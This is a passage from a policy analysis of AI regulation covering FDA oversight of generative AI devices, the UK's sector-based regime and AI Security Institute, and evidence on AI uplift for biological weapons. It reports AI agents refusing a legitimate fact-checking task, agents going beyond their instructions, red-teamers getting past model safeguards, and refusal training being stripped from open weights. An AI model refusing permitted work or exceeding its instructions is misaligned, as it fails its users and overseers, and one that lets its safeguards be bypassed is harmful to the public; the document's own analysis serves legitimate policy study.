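The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if the company monitors the device more closely afterwards. The company could repeat the original benchmarks from time to time, ask independent clinicians to review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance.

Innolitics strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also argues that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Innolitics sells services to these companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its point about changing software is sound, because a study of last year's model may reveal little about this year's.

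But monitoring finds many failures only after they have affected patients. That may be acceptable for a device that recommends a cream for a rash, because the company can probably correct its advice before anyone is seriously harmed. It would be much harder to justify for software that starts stroke treatment, where the first error could kill someone. The FDA could use the two-axis grid to decide where to allow the exchange, but it has not proposed any limits.

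### Agents and models from other companies

Some health care software can now plan a task, look up records and place orders. Covington reports that the FDA considers some of these agents devices, depending on their functions, and that it has not proposed separate rules for them. The benchmark for agents would test whether they plan within safe limits, detect when a tool has failed, and ask a person before doing something irreversible.

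McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc calls its product an "agentic clinical AI platform" that lets clinicians deploy agents for various tasks. The FDA's clearance covers only one device function, insulin management for adults with type 2 diabetes under a clinician's plan. An agent that managed blood pressure drugs would need its own legal basis, even if it ran on the same platform.

Many device manufacturers will build on another company's general-purpose AI model, which the FDA calls a foundation model. In 2024, the FDA warned that these manufacturers may struggle to find out how the model works or what data its developer used. The developer can also change the model after the device goes on sale. The manufacturer remains responsible for the device's safety, and the FDA has asked what contracts or technical controls would help manufacturers detect and respond to such changes.

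One proposal is a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information such as the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's policy on announcing updates. With the developer's permission, a device manufacturer could refer the FDA to the file without seeing its contents. The FDA's approval of a device would not extend to the model. The manufacturer would still have to show independently that its device was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

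The FDA concedes in its questions that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices may bring in only a small part of a large AI company's revenue, and a master file could expose weaknesses the company would rather keep private. Some developers might still take part to attract medical customers. The EU's AI Act goes further by making supplier agreements compulsory for high-risk systems, but those agreements give information to the customer rather than to a regulator with the expertise to compare several models, as a master file would.

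### What the FDA heard back

The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely varied advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the two-axis structure "a meaningful conceptual advance" but asked the FDA to refine it. It warned that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. It also wanted the rules to reflect the experience of the hospitals and clinics that have to fit these tools into their work.

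The day after the deadline, officials from the FDA and the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, discussed their plans at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The FDA does not appear to have published draft guidance since then.

### Regulating the device instead of the model

The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to the discussion paper quoted by Innolitics. It evaluates the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, not just the underlying model.

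UpDoc shows why it makes sense to evaluate the finished product. IntuitionLabs reports that the company's 2024 design used several general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A test of GPT-4 alone might have shown that it sometimes recommended the wrong insulin dose. Such errors would matter a great deal in a chatbot that gave its own dosing advice, but much less in an app that leaves the calculation to a separate program. A model with excellent scores on medical exams could still be dangerous in an app that recorded readings wrongly.

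This approach also deals with autonomy better than the EU's product rules do. The FDA's grid treats independent action as a separate source of risk, and the proposed tests cover the permissions and checkpoints the manufacturer builds around the model. If the agency adopts them, a manufacturer that removes the clinician's approval step would face stricter expectations, even if the model and the medical purpose stay the same.

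No one at the FDA evaluates a language model across all its uses. If ten manufacturers build devices on the same model, each has to find the model's weaknesses separately, unless the developer files a useful master file or the manufacturers share what they learn. If a failure is rare in each device, it might take a long time to recognise that the devices share it.

Regulating only medical devices creates a larger gap. Under the FDA's proposed tests, a diabetes app should refuse to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, because the question has nothing to do with diabetes. The tests would check whether the app stays on its subject, but not whether the model has dangerous knowledge. The app's refusal protects the public very little if the same model answers the question in a general chat assistant that is not a medical device.

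The same limit applies to agents. The FDA could require a hospital's ordering system to ask a doctor before it prescribes a drug, but it would have no authority over an agent built on the same model that deletes a company's files or makes an unauthorised payment. A developer could have its model in several carefully tested medical devices and still sell it for every other purpose without FDA review.

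## The United Kingdom's reliance on existing regulators

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Its general policy is to divide AI regulation among existing regulators, much as the FDA regulates language models that are medical devices and leaves other uses to other bodies. The medicines regulator deals with AI in medicine, the communications regulator with AI in online services, and so on, mostly under laws that Parliament wrote for other products.

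### Five principles without new powers

The policy goes back to 2018, when the government agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate, according to Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, a study in the journal Internet Policy Review. Ministers set it out more fully in March 2023 in a White Paper, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asks regulators to apply five principles:

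1. AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable.
2. Organisations should be open enough about how they use AI, and able to explain its decisions.
3. AI should treat people fairly.
4. Organisations should oversee their AI properly, with clear lines of responsibility.
5. People should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

Each regulator interprets the principles for its own field and enforces them only as far as its existing powers allow. A data protection regulator might apply the fairness principle to software that sorts CVs, and a financial regulator might apply it to loan prices.

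The United Kingdom regulates uses of AI instead of the technology mainly because the danger depends on the use. Roberts and colleagues give the example of an image-recognition system that can look for potholes in a road or signs of skin cancer. Missing a cancer is much more serious than missing a pothole, so a single rule for image recognition would be too strict for potholes or too lax for cancer. The government also worried that new legal duties would hold back innovation and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. For the same reason, it described AI by two characteristics, adaptiveness and autonomy, instead of writing a fixed definition. As in the EU's AI Act, autonomy helps identify what counts as AI but does not measure how dangerous it is.

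The principles have no legal force of their own. The White Paper anticipated a later duty on regulators to "have due regard" to them, but the government does not appear to have introduced one. The White Paper also promised a central team to keep a register of AI risks, look out for new ones and find gaps between regulators. Roberts and colleagues quote its statement that "it is not yet clear how responsibility and liability" should be divided among the companies that build, adapt and use a system.

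### What the government conceded in 2024

The UK government responded to its consultation in February 2024, in a document with the same title as the White Paper. The foreword defends the sector-based approach as flexible enough to deal with societal harms, misuse and autonomy. But the response makes an exception for what it calls highly capable general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the time.

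The UK government conceded that general-purpose models do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, so some of their risks might go without effective controls. It also accepted that every country will eventually need AI legislation, once people understand the risks well enough. Until then, it preferred voluntary commitments from developers. It suggested that any binding rules might apply to models above a threshold of training compute or measured capability, although it had chosen to regulate almost all other AI by the sector in which it is used.

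### What happened to the binding rules

Labour won the general election in July 2024 and seemed ready to act on this. In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, it promised, as BusinessCloud reported, to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not announce a bill.

No bill had appeared by the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found no dedicated AI bill in the speech or the government's official guide to it, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes such a bill as "conspicuously absent". AI comes up mainly in the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test new products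 in real settings under controlled conditions. This would make it easier to try out AI, but it places no duty on the developers of powerful models.

Ministers have since given different impressions of what they intend. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Three days later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about a series of incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. The measures in his *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) were funding, security guidance and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would strengthen the defences of essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the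 government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree how far the rules should go.

In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary" but added that ministers would not "look to law alone". In the accompanying Cabinet Office press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government said it would explore changing the cyber bill to address loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight, and the reporting of near misses.

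#### Two readings of the cyber bill

The government proposed an amendment to the bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government find out how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and more detailed regulations would follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same clause much more broadly, as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests, and penalise those that refuse.

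These accounts can be reconciled, because Telecompaper describes the government's aim and Smith describes how far the wording might stretch. Even on the broad reading, whether the bill applies depends largely on the sector. Smith explains that if an energy company used an AI model, the bill could cover the model and its developer as a critical supplier. The developer would be covered because of who its customers were, so a more dangerous model that no essential service relied on might not be covered.

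Some MPs wanted to go further with an amendment to the bill, described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. It would let the government shut down data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. This power would depend on the danger, whatever the sector, but the government would use it to respond to emergencies, not to check systems before release.

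#### The business secretary's objection

On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on the most advanced AI models and opposed a legal duty to have them independently tested before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and that Britain might lose access to the models if it tried. He said it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He pointed instead to the existing sector-based oversight (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*).

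Some evidence supports the worry about access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. The UK had no AI law, so such a law can't explain its 7%. The gap of four percentage points gives a rough idea of how much the EU's additional rules might affect releases, though other differences between the two markets could explain part of it. A strict British law might have a larger effect, because a developer gives up less revenue by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU.

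But Reynolds treats this argument about cost as if it settled whether Parliament can act. According to Constantin, the Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is right as a matter of law, and Parliament already sets such terms for medical devices and online services from abroad. A narrow duty, such as sharing test results that a developer already has, would also give the developer much less reason to leave than a licensing system would.

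The government has not fulfilled its July 2024 promise. The cyber bill could give ministers some influence over developers through their customers in essential services, but the government has not proposed general rules for the most powerful models.

### One assistant and four regulators

In a variation on the earlier example, an American company sells British customers a chat assistant for "any task". Whether a UK regulator can act depends on what the assistant does for those customers and how the company presents it.

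#### Medical advice

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Software is a medical device under these rules if its manufacturer intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The manufacturer's label, instructions and promotional material are the evidence of that intent. This test is close to the EU's and narrower than the FDA's.

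If a company advertises its assistant for checking symptoms, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can treat it as a medical device. Under the agency's guidance, a general disclaimer does not prevent this if the company makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. If the company advertises only help with "any task", the MHRA has little basis for treating the assistant as a device, even though a user can still describe chest pain and get a diagnosis. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the UK at launch, so the agency did not have to make an early decision on a product much closer to qualifying as a device.

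Once software counts as a medical device, the manufacturer is responsible for it. A foreign manufacturer must appoint a representative in the UK, and the MHRA can order the manufacturer to fix the product or suspend sales. But the check before sale can be light, because the 2002 rules put much software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers assess their own products. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. In October 2026 the MHRA was still discussing its plans for generative AI with the FDA.

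#### Harmful content

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social media and search engines, and it did not include chatbots as a category. In an open letter in November 2024, Ofcom explained when a chatbot is covered:

- Users can share the chatbot's text, images or videos with other users of the service, or can make chatbots that others use.
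- The chatbot searches more than one website or database.
- It can generate pornography, in which case the provider must check users' ages.

An assistant that searches the web is therefore probably covered as a search service, at least for that function. The provider must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it, with extra duties if children are likely to use the service. These duties apply even to an American provider if it has a significant number of British users. Ofcom can fine the provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

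But an assistant that only talks privately to one person, and draws its answers from the model alone, can fall outside the Act. If it encouraged a lonely teenager to harm himself, the Act would not apply because nobody else could see the conversation. Whether the Act applies depends on how content reaches people, which made sense for social media, where most of the harm came from other users.

Ofcom ran into this limit after the Grok image incident in January 2026, when it could investigate the social network X but not the making of images in the separate Grok app. In February the government promised to put all chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, and it chose to do so through the Crime and Policing Act 2026. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's review of developments up to May, covers the new Act's AI provisions. The new Act appears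 to give ministers a power to amend the online safety rules. If so, private chatbots would come under the duties only when ministers used that power, and dangerous but legal advice would still not be covered.

#### Personal data

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has the widest reach of the four, because data protection law applies to nearly any use of information about identifiable people. The assistant's developer may have trained the model on such information, and users enter more of it every day. If the assistant invents a criminal record for someone, the ICO can investigate whether the company has broken its duty to keep personal data accurate.

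The law places responsibility on whoever decides why and how to use the data. That may be the developer for the training data, and an employer for the CVs it feeds into the assistant. A company must assess the impact before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The ICO can demand information, order a company to stop using data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

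The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for companies to make significant decisions using software alone, though people keep the right to contest them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has also given advice on AI, including five steps for combating AI-powered cyber threats that Osborne Clarke listed in May 2026. These measures deal with how organisations protect and use data. If an AI assistant gives bad advice without misusing anyone's data, the ICO has no obvious reason to intervene.

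#### Unsafe products

Local trading standards officers and the Office for Product Safety and Standards enforce the General Product Safety Regulations 2005, which require consumer products to be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers update these and many other product rules. The Act itself sets few requirements, so a manufacturer's duties change only when ministers make regulations under it.

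The 2025 Act defines a product as a tangible item. Ministers could therefore use it to regulate an AI assistant in a talking doll, but not the same assistant on a website. Inspectors could enforce the rules against the doll's manufacturer, importer or seller. The Act is worded more clearly than the EU's general product safety law, but it also excludes the website more decisively. Northern Ireland is a partial exception because many EU product rules still apply there.

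#### The four triggers side by side

| | Fact that brings the assistant in | Who is responsible | Main harms | First check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA | A stated medical purpose | Manufacturer | Injury and illness | Before sale, often by the manufacturer |
| Ofcom | Sharing, web search or pornography | Service provider | Illegal content and harm to children | Provider's own risk assessment |
| ICO | Use of personal data | Whoever decides how to use the data | Misuse of data and unfair decisions | Impact assessment before high-risk use |
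| Product safety authorities | Being part of a physical product | Manufacturer, importer or seller | Danger to health and safety | Before sale, usually by the manufacturer |

The company controls several of these facts. It can drop a medical claim, turn off web search or stay out of the toy business without changing the model. Avoiding data protection law would be much harder.

None of the four facts concerns the model's ability to help with a weapon, act without approval or mislead a tester. A regulator might still encounter one of these problems in its own field. For example, an agent emailing patients' records to a stranger would fall within the ICO's remit, but an agent deleting a company's product designs would not, because the designs contain no personal data.

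### The AI Security Institute

The government's AI Security Institute examines the models themselves. It grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and has more than 100 technical specialists. It tests what advanced models can do in areas such as hacking, biology and acting without supervision, and it tries to get past their safeguards. According to Narayan, it also works with developers to fix weaknesses before release. Unlike the four regulators, it can test a model without waiting for a medical claim or a physical product.

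But the institute is part of a government department, not a regulator. No Act of Parliament gives it the power to demand a model, make a developer fix a problem or stop a release. Developers give it access by agreement.

This still seems to be the position in December 2026. Narayan, the minister, told Parliament on 12 October that the government had spent weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). It would not have needed to negotiate if it could have ordered developers to hand the models over. Narayan also confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. Reynolds's refusal in December to make testing compulsory also suggests that it remains voluntary. The cyber bill could change this if Smith's reading is right, but the amendment would give its powers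 to the government, and Telecompaper reports that detailed regulations have yet to follow.

When developers grant access by agreement, they may show a research partner things they would hide from an inspector, and the institute can examine a new model without first proving its legal authority to do so. Officials fear that creating a new regulator could end the institute's early access to American models, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin.

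That fear also shows how weak the arrangement is. If a developer can withdraw its cooperation because it dislikes a new law, it can also withdraw because it expects a bad test result. In his October speech, Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The institute can supply evidence that a system is too dangerous, but it currently has no power to make developers do what the minister asked.

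In the same speech, Narayan compared the government's task to the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833. He said earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. This is a good argument for expert institutions, but the comparison is awkward for the institute because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills.

### Expertise, proportion and speed

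One argument for relying on existing regulators is their expertise. The MHRA understands how a wrong dose can harm a patient, and a new AI regulator would have to learn this or keep asking the MHRA. Roberts and colleagues point out that the British approach has encouraged different bodies to develop their own methods. In 2015 the financial regulator launched a sandbox for supervised trials, which regulators around the world have copied. The College of Policing wrote national guidance on live facial recognition that applies data protection and human rights law to a specific police practice.

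Regulators can also adjust their scrutiny to the stakes in their own field. When existing law is not enough, Parliament can pass a law for a specific use, as it did for self-driving cars with the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

Devolution gives the UK another reason to rely on existing regulators. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control much of their own health and education policy, while the UK Parliament controls data protection. A single AI law covering all these fields would need the devolved governments' consent or cause a difficult argument over powers.

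The speed of the British approach is harder to judge. A regulator can publish new guidance in months, while the EU had to revise its draft AI Act when large language models became popular and amended the final Act in 2026. But guidance can only explain existing law. Ofcom set out its position on chatbots in November 2024, and the government promised to close the legal gap for private chatbots 15 months later, after a scandal. The British approach is probably faster for problems that existing powers cover, but a regulator that needs a new power has to wait for legislation, much as it would anywhere else.

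Expertise was also uneven from the start. The equalities regulator produced no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021, although discrimination is one of the best-known risks of automated hiring. A government-commissioned report by the Alan Turing Institute found "significant readiness gaps" among regulators. Government salaries make it hard to recruit AI specialists, and each of the many regulators has to find its own. In 2024 the government announced £10 million to improve regulators' skills, which is a small amount to share among so many bodies.

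Roberts and colleagues wrote under a Conservative government that they thought was weakening its regulators, and some of their evidence is now out of date. For example, they criticised a plan to let ministers approve the ICO's codes of practice, but the plan did not become law. Their argument about general-purpose AI has dated less. They doubted that existing powers were sufficient for systems that affect every sector at once, and they expected even a well-funded central team to struggle to coordinate so many regulators. If each regulator interpreted the five principles differently, companies could look for "the regulatory path of least resistance".

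The chat assistant example supports most of this. Its maker can choose a path by changing a few claims or features, and a business customer may be unable to repair a fault it finds in the model. Coordination seems less important, because better coordination would not have helped Ofcom with private chatbots. All four regulators could agree that an assistant was dangerous and still lack the power to act against its developer.

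## Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon

A general-purpose assistant might give a user accurate, useful help with one step towards a biological or chemical weapon. The user may have posed as a student, or asked something that a vaccine researcher might also ask. How much this should worry legislators depends on how much the answer helps someone who could not have managed the step alone.

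### How much AI helps people without training

Researchers call this extra help "uplift". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) measures uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons against what a person could achieve with search engines, published papers and other public sources. A model that only repeats an encyclopaedia entry, even an alarming one, gives no uplift.

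Early experiments found little evidence that language models would help an attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over using the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. The research organisation RAND likewise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model.

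Later models did much better on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants worked on eight sets of these tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest, using either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models of 2025. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of them.

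The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a similar comparison. Non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and those with AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of producing a feasible set. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group did. The institute also found that the best models outscored biologists with PhDs on open questions and on diagnosing failed experiments, though they still struggled to complete a whole DNA design task.

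Carrying out an experiment takes much more than a written plan, and the largest public trial in a real laboratory had a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

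Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), who did not have AI. With only nine successes in total, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times that rate.

Other measures favoured AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range included no benefit. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

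One explanation for the poor completion rate is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and cannot easily get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation, based on a rereading of the participants' conversations and notebooks. The models had often given wrong advice at a planning step that required no manual skill. Among participants who nevertheless went into the laboratory with a workable plan, as many as 41% may have succeeded at the practical step that followed. That figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since those who found the right plan were probably more able than most. But the paper also reports that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

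*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, because a few novices finished the core tasks without AI. However, more than nine in ten of those working without AI did not finish them.

The laboratory trial is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but only weak evidence about those on sale now. No public trial of the same size appears to have repeated it with newer models. Developers have meanwhile begun to test whether models can do laboratory work themselves, which a trial of novices would miss. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's model could carry out on its own. A user's lack of laboratory skill matters less if the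 model can direct automated equipment.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) stresses the gap between test scores and an estimate of real-world risk. An attacker also needs money, materials, secrecy and a way to spread the agent, none of which these experiments measured. The evidence shows that expert advice on biology has become much easier to get, but it doesn't give the probability of an attack.

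Officials and developers take the possibility seriously. The head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, warned in October that AI could change the biological weapons threat (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026). In a letter to the White House, US senator Ossoff (2026) quotes a statement by researchers and AI executives that there is "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers "will meaningfully erode".

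### The safeguards developers have added

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some run a second model that monitors conversations and blocks harmful answers. They may also ban users or pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly because its own trials had shown that the model made novices notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon.

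The UK's AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the second's. This is progress, although AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which used ordinary models with their safeguards on, almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

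Safeguards protect least when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who downloads them can easily remove the model's training to refuse requests and run it without filters. Some developers of specialised biological models keep them closed for this reason. AISI has since built a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from published papers (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). If agents can, keeping a tool closed will protect the public less.

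Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate work. When Turner asked AI agents to fact-check his review of biosecurity research, nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he finished the checking by hand.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked five worrying cases of biology research on Claude. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company did so voluntarily. The users were scientists, a group that the trials with novices do not cover. A little help might matter more to someone who already has a laboratory and knows how to use it.

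### Why the sectoral triggers miss this case

Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act does not cover a general assistant. Even when the assistant is part of a regulated product, the dangerous-failure test covers only harm from a failure, and an assistant can help someone build a weapon without malfunctioning. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, does not include help with weapons.

The FDA could act only if the assistant were a medical device, and would then examine whether its medical functions were safe and effective.

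In the UK, Ofcom's powers come closest to covering this hazard. The Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content include terrorism content, and British terrorism law makes it an offence to give instruction in making chemical or biological weapons. But the Act does not cover every private chatbot, and even where it applies, a correct answer to a question that sounds like ordinary research may not be illegal content. The hazard does not trigger the powers of the medicines, data protection or product safety authorities.

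These gaps all arise because product law was written to prevent accidents in which, typically, a product does something its maker did not want and hurts its user or someone nearby. An assistant that gives someone knowledge useful for building a weapon is doing what its maker designed it to do, answering questions well. The harm comes later, when a criminal decides to use that knowledge for a purpose the provider does not share and has probably forbidden in its terms.

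Requiring an AI system to be more accurate reduces the harm from malfunctions but can increase the harm from correct answers. Correcting a medical assistant's wrong advice about insulin protects the patient, whereas wrong advice about a weapon protects the public. In the laboratory trial, the models' mistakes seem to have helped stop novices from succeeding. A rule that rewarded only accuracy would remove that protection.

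A regulator would be using a poor legal test if it treated the answer as a malfunction of the safeguards, even though that description works in ordinary language because the filter should have blocked it. Under this test, a company with a good filter would have a malfunction whenever someone got past it, but could avoid such malfunctions by removing the filter. The filter on a website assistant is also not a safety component of an Annex I product, as the earlier self-harm example showed.

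There is a reasonable argument for leaving crime to criminal law rather than product law. In 2013, two brothers attacked the Boston Marathon with bombs made from pressure cookers. The EU adopted its current Pressure Equipment Directive the following year, without any requirement aimed at that use. No sensible design change would stop people from making bombs out of pressure cookers without also stopping people from cooking with them.

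That argument is weaker for a hosted assistant because its provider, unlike the cooker's manufacturer, receives each request and can examine the conversation and refuse to answer. The provider also continues to supply help after the sale, with each answer. The comparison with the cooker is closer for a model that people run on their own computers, although the developer could still have tested what information the model could provide before publishing it.

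### Whether foreseeable misuse closes the gap

The AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse seems to cover using a model to help build a weapon. The definition does not exclude criminal use, and a developer that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon can hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

Foreseeable misuse adds duties only for a provider whose system is already high-risk for another reason. A provider that consistently excludes every Annex III use does not have those duties, regardless of what biological information its model can provide.

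Legislators could make foreseeable misuse enough on its own to trigger the rules. They came close with the July ban on systems that foreseeably generate sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. A similar rule for weapons would be harder to apply. An abusive image is harmful in itself, and a trained person can normally recognise it. But most biology that could help an attacker also helps many researchers, and an otherwise harmless answer can be harmful if it supplies the one detail an attacker lacked.

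A workable rule would therefore have to specify how much uplift is too much, for what kind of user, and how to test for it. Such a rule would depend mostly on what the model can do, so the word "misuse" would add little.

### Export controls

Some older laws do regulate things based on how dangerous they are in themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes controls on DNA synthesis and exports as the primary regulatory safeguards against making harmful biological agents from scratch. It also warns that enforcement is not keeping up as the technical barriers fall.

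Export controls cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The EU, the US and the UK publish lists of these items, and many exports of them require a licence. The lists include certain pathogens, toxins, chemicals and laboratory equipment. They also include "technology", meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use listed goods. Emailing a controlled design abroad can count as an export. Under US rules, showing it to a foreign citizen in the US can also count as one.

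Export control law fits the weapons case better than product law does. A seller cannot remove an item from the control list by advertising it for another use. The rules exist because a third party might commit a crime, and the licensing decision comes before the information is shared. Catch-all provisions also cover unlisted items when an exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the buyer wants an item for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

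EU export controls exempt technology in the public domain and basic scientific research, and the American ones exclude published information and fundamental research. These exemptions are sensible, since requiring a licence for textbooks would damage science and attackers can already get published facts. But AI models learn largely from public text. Even if each statement in a dangerous answer might be available in a library, the model helps the user by choosing the right statements, fitting them to the user's situation and explaining why the last attempt failed.

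It is unclear how the exemptions apply to such an answer. A provider could argue that it contains only public facts. An authority could reply that nobody had published those facts together, and that a private reply to one person is not a publication. The authority's argument seems reasonable for detailed advice on a particular problem, but much less so for a summary of three papers.

Export controls are also hard to apply to open-ended answers. An export officer can classify a fermenter or a set of drawings before it ships, but the provider of an AI assistant does not know what the next answer will contain, and the assistant may produce millions of answers a day. The provider often doesn't know the user's nationality or true purpose either. The catch-all provisions depend on what the exporter knows, so a user who lies well may not trigger them. In many cases there is no export, for example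 when an American company answers an American citizen in the United States.

### Controls on dangerous materials

Other laws control the materials themselves. American laboratories must register with the government before they can hold listed pathogens and toxins, and the people with access must pass a security check. British laboratories must notify the government of any listed agents they hold and keep them secure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare many of the plants that handle listed chemicals and open them to inspection. The Convention's ban also covers any unlisted toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon.

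These laws apply to an attacker whether his instructions came from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague, but not to a provider that holds no pathogens and supplies only text. Criminal law covers some teaching. In the US, for instance, it is a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it in a violent crime. But a company that answers a question whose purpose is disguised normally lacks that knowledge.

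### Screening DNA orders instead

Many biosecurity specialists conclude that governments should concentrate on the point where an attacker needs physical materials as well as knowledge. For some biological weapons, an attacker would need synthetic DNA, which relatively few companies make. A company can compare each order with a list of "sequences of concern" from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and verify the customer's identity. This screening works whether or not the attacker has help from AI, and it leaves people free to discuss biology.

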